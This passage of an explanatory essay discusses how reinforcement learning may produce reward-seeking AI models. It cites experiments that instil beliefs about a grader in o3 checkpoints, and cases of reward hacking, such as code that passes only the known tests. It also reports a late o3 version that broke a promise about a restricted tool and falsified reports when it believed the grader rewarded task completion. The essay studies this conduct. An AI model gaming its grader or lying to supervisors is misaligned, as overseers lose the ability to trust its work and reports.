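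What a model learns from text also affects how reinforcement learning can change it. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* examines this in a simplified simulation, including what it calls rich-get-richer dynamics. The arithmetic for rereading the goal shows how a common habit can gain more from training. When 40% of attempts included rereading, one round of training raised the share to 52%. If only 1% had included it and training had favoured it by the same ratio, the share would have risen to about 1.6%. In a separate simulation by Soubki and colleagues, a trait absent from every response could not spread, however useful it might have been.

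### Does training favour an agent that wants a high score?

Reinforcement learning could also give a model a goal that nobody intended. *Reward-seeking* means working out what the *grader*, the person or program that scores the model, will reward and acting on it. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this from *reward-hacking*, in which a model gets a high reward by doing something its designers didn't intend. In one well-known case of reward-hacking, a program learned to earn a high score by spinning a boat, but it had no concept of a grader. Conversely, a reward-seeking model might do what its designers wanted, such as not cheating on a programming test, but only because it expects the grader to notice cheating.

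The difference between the boat program and a reward-seeker resembles the difference between chaining and planning. The boat program repeats actions that have been rewarded, like a crow that fetches a stone out of habit. A reward-seeker treats the task as a subgoal and the reward as the more distant goal.

#### Why varied training might produce reward-seeking

Suppose a developer can run 10,000 practice attempts, split evenly between kinds of task. If there are ten kinds, a trick that works on only one of them can help in 1,000 attempts. If there are 1,000 kinds, it can help in only ten. Working out what the grader rewards could help in all 10,000 attempts either way, so it gains an advantage over narrower tricks as the tasks become more varied.

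*Physics of RL* turns this reasoning into a simple mathematical model, in which enough variety in training made reward-seeking dominant by the end even when it was very rare at the start. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce a more general framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies, such as reward-seeking, that work across many environments.

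Varied training could also strengthen general skills other than reward-seeking. In the discussion of *Physics of RL*, one commenter pointed out that arithmetic is useful in many environments and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Keeping subgoals subordinate to an instructed goal is also widely useful, so varied training could strengthen that too. We can predict that varied training favours general strategies, but we need experiments to find out which ones a particular model learns.

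#### Changing what the model thinks its grader wants

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did such an experiment in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which focused on capabilities and did not include safety training. The experiment used a choice between two ways of writing the same code, a *list comprehension* and a *for-loop*.

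They made two copies of each version. One copy learned from invented articles and textbooks that its grader preferred comprehensions while OpenAI's leadership preferred for-loops. The other learned the reverse. They also ran the test with users, or a fictional EU regulation, in place of the leadership. They then compared how often the two copies wrote comprehensions:

Grader gap = rate when the grader prefers comprehensions − rate when the grader prefers for-loops

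For example, if the copies used comprehensions 70% and 40% of the time, the gap would be 30 percentage points. A model that ignored both preferences would have a gap of about zero, and one that sided with the leadership would have a negative gap.

This is similar to outcome devaluation, because Højmark and colleagues changed what the model believed about the grader but kept the coding task the same. If the model's behaviour then changes, the belief must be one of its causes.

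The grader gap tended to grow from the early versions to the late ones. It stayed small when neither of the two authorities was the grader, so the model had not simply become more obedient to everyone. In another example, a late version answered 4 when the researchers asked for a random odd number but a stray block of data suggested that a grader would reward even ones.

Højmark and colleagues also checked their method on models that other researchers had deliberately trained to reward-hack. The average gap for comprehensions was 86 points in one of these models and 33 in the unmodified model. The change was much smaller in a weaker reward-hacker, so the method seems to detect roughly what it should.

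The trend in o3 may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same approach on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two models differ in many ways, so we can't tell which difference was responsible, but reinforcement learning evidently doesn't always produce a measurable increase in reward-seeking.

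Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* takes a position between the two arguments. It describes the misbehaviour of current AIs, such as writing code that passes only the known tests, as "still somewhat incoherent" but increasingly like an effort to do well in training and evaluations. On this view, AIs could later become more coherent, around a goal that their developers did not choose.

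### One task or many

A freelance translator might work on a pamphlet for one political party on Monday and one for its rival on Tuesday. Each job can be coherent, with every step serving the finished pamphlet, even though the pamphlets have opposite aims. The translator has a stable goal across both jobs only if something else connects them, such as earning money.

AI agents, too, can be coherent within a task without having stable goals across tasks. An agent might make every step of a software repair serve that repair, then work just as coherently for another user with a conflicting aim. By contrast, a reward-seeking agent, like a translator who cares only about the money, would pursue the same goal in coding, trading and research.

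The animal experiments almost entirely test coherence within a single task, such as whether a crow fetches the right tool to get a piece of meat, or whether an ape stops collecting sticks once it has one long enough. The goal is nearly always food, and the experimenters usually make sure that the animal wants it. If a crow wants meat in two experiments, that shows only that it likes meat, so we learn little about whether competence makes an animal's goals more stable across different kinds of task.

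The two opposed arguments are also about different kinds of coherence. The long-task argument is that capable agents will be coherent within a task. The survey was about whether a single fixed utility function could explain everything an entity does, which is closer to having stable goals across tasks. Both conclusions could be true, since AI agents could become excellent at finishing tasks without having any lasting goal of their own.

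Whether they acquire one probably depends on their training history. Højmark and colleagues mention a program that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. As with the crow's stone and meat, either goal would have led to success in training. To study this problem, Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on more than 100 sequences of tasks and observed them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They report that salient features were an important influence on what the agents went on to pursue. An agent's later goals may therefore depend on what stood out during training, however competent it is.

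### A well-held goal can be a bad one

An agent can be very good at holding a goal it should not have. The Claude models that broke into real systems during security tests stayed on task for many hours, and better focus would only have made them more harmful. We can use the coherence of an agent's behaviour to predict how much of its ability will go towards its goal, but we have to judge the goal separately.

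Another experiment by Højmark and colleagues shows why subordination isn't always desirable. A model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, and then found that it needed the tool to complete its task. The researchers had taught one copy of the model that its grader rewarded honesty and another that its grader rewarded finishing the task by any means. This made little difference to the copies' honesty in the early version of o3 but a large difference in the late version. The same thing happened in a second test, where the model was under pressure to falsify reports.

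By the standard we applied to the crow, the late version treated honesty much as an agent should treat a subgoal. It was more honest when honesty served the grader's preferences and less honest when it did not. A crow behaves sensibly when it drops a stone that is no longer useful, but most people would want an AI system to stay honest even when honesty no longer benefits it.
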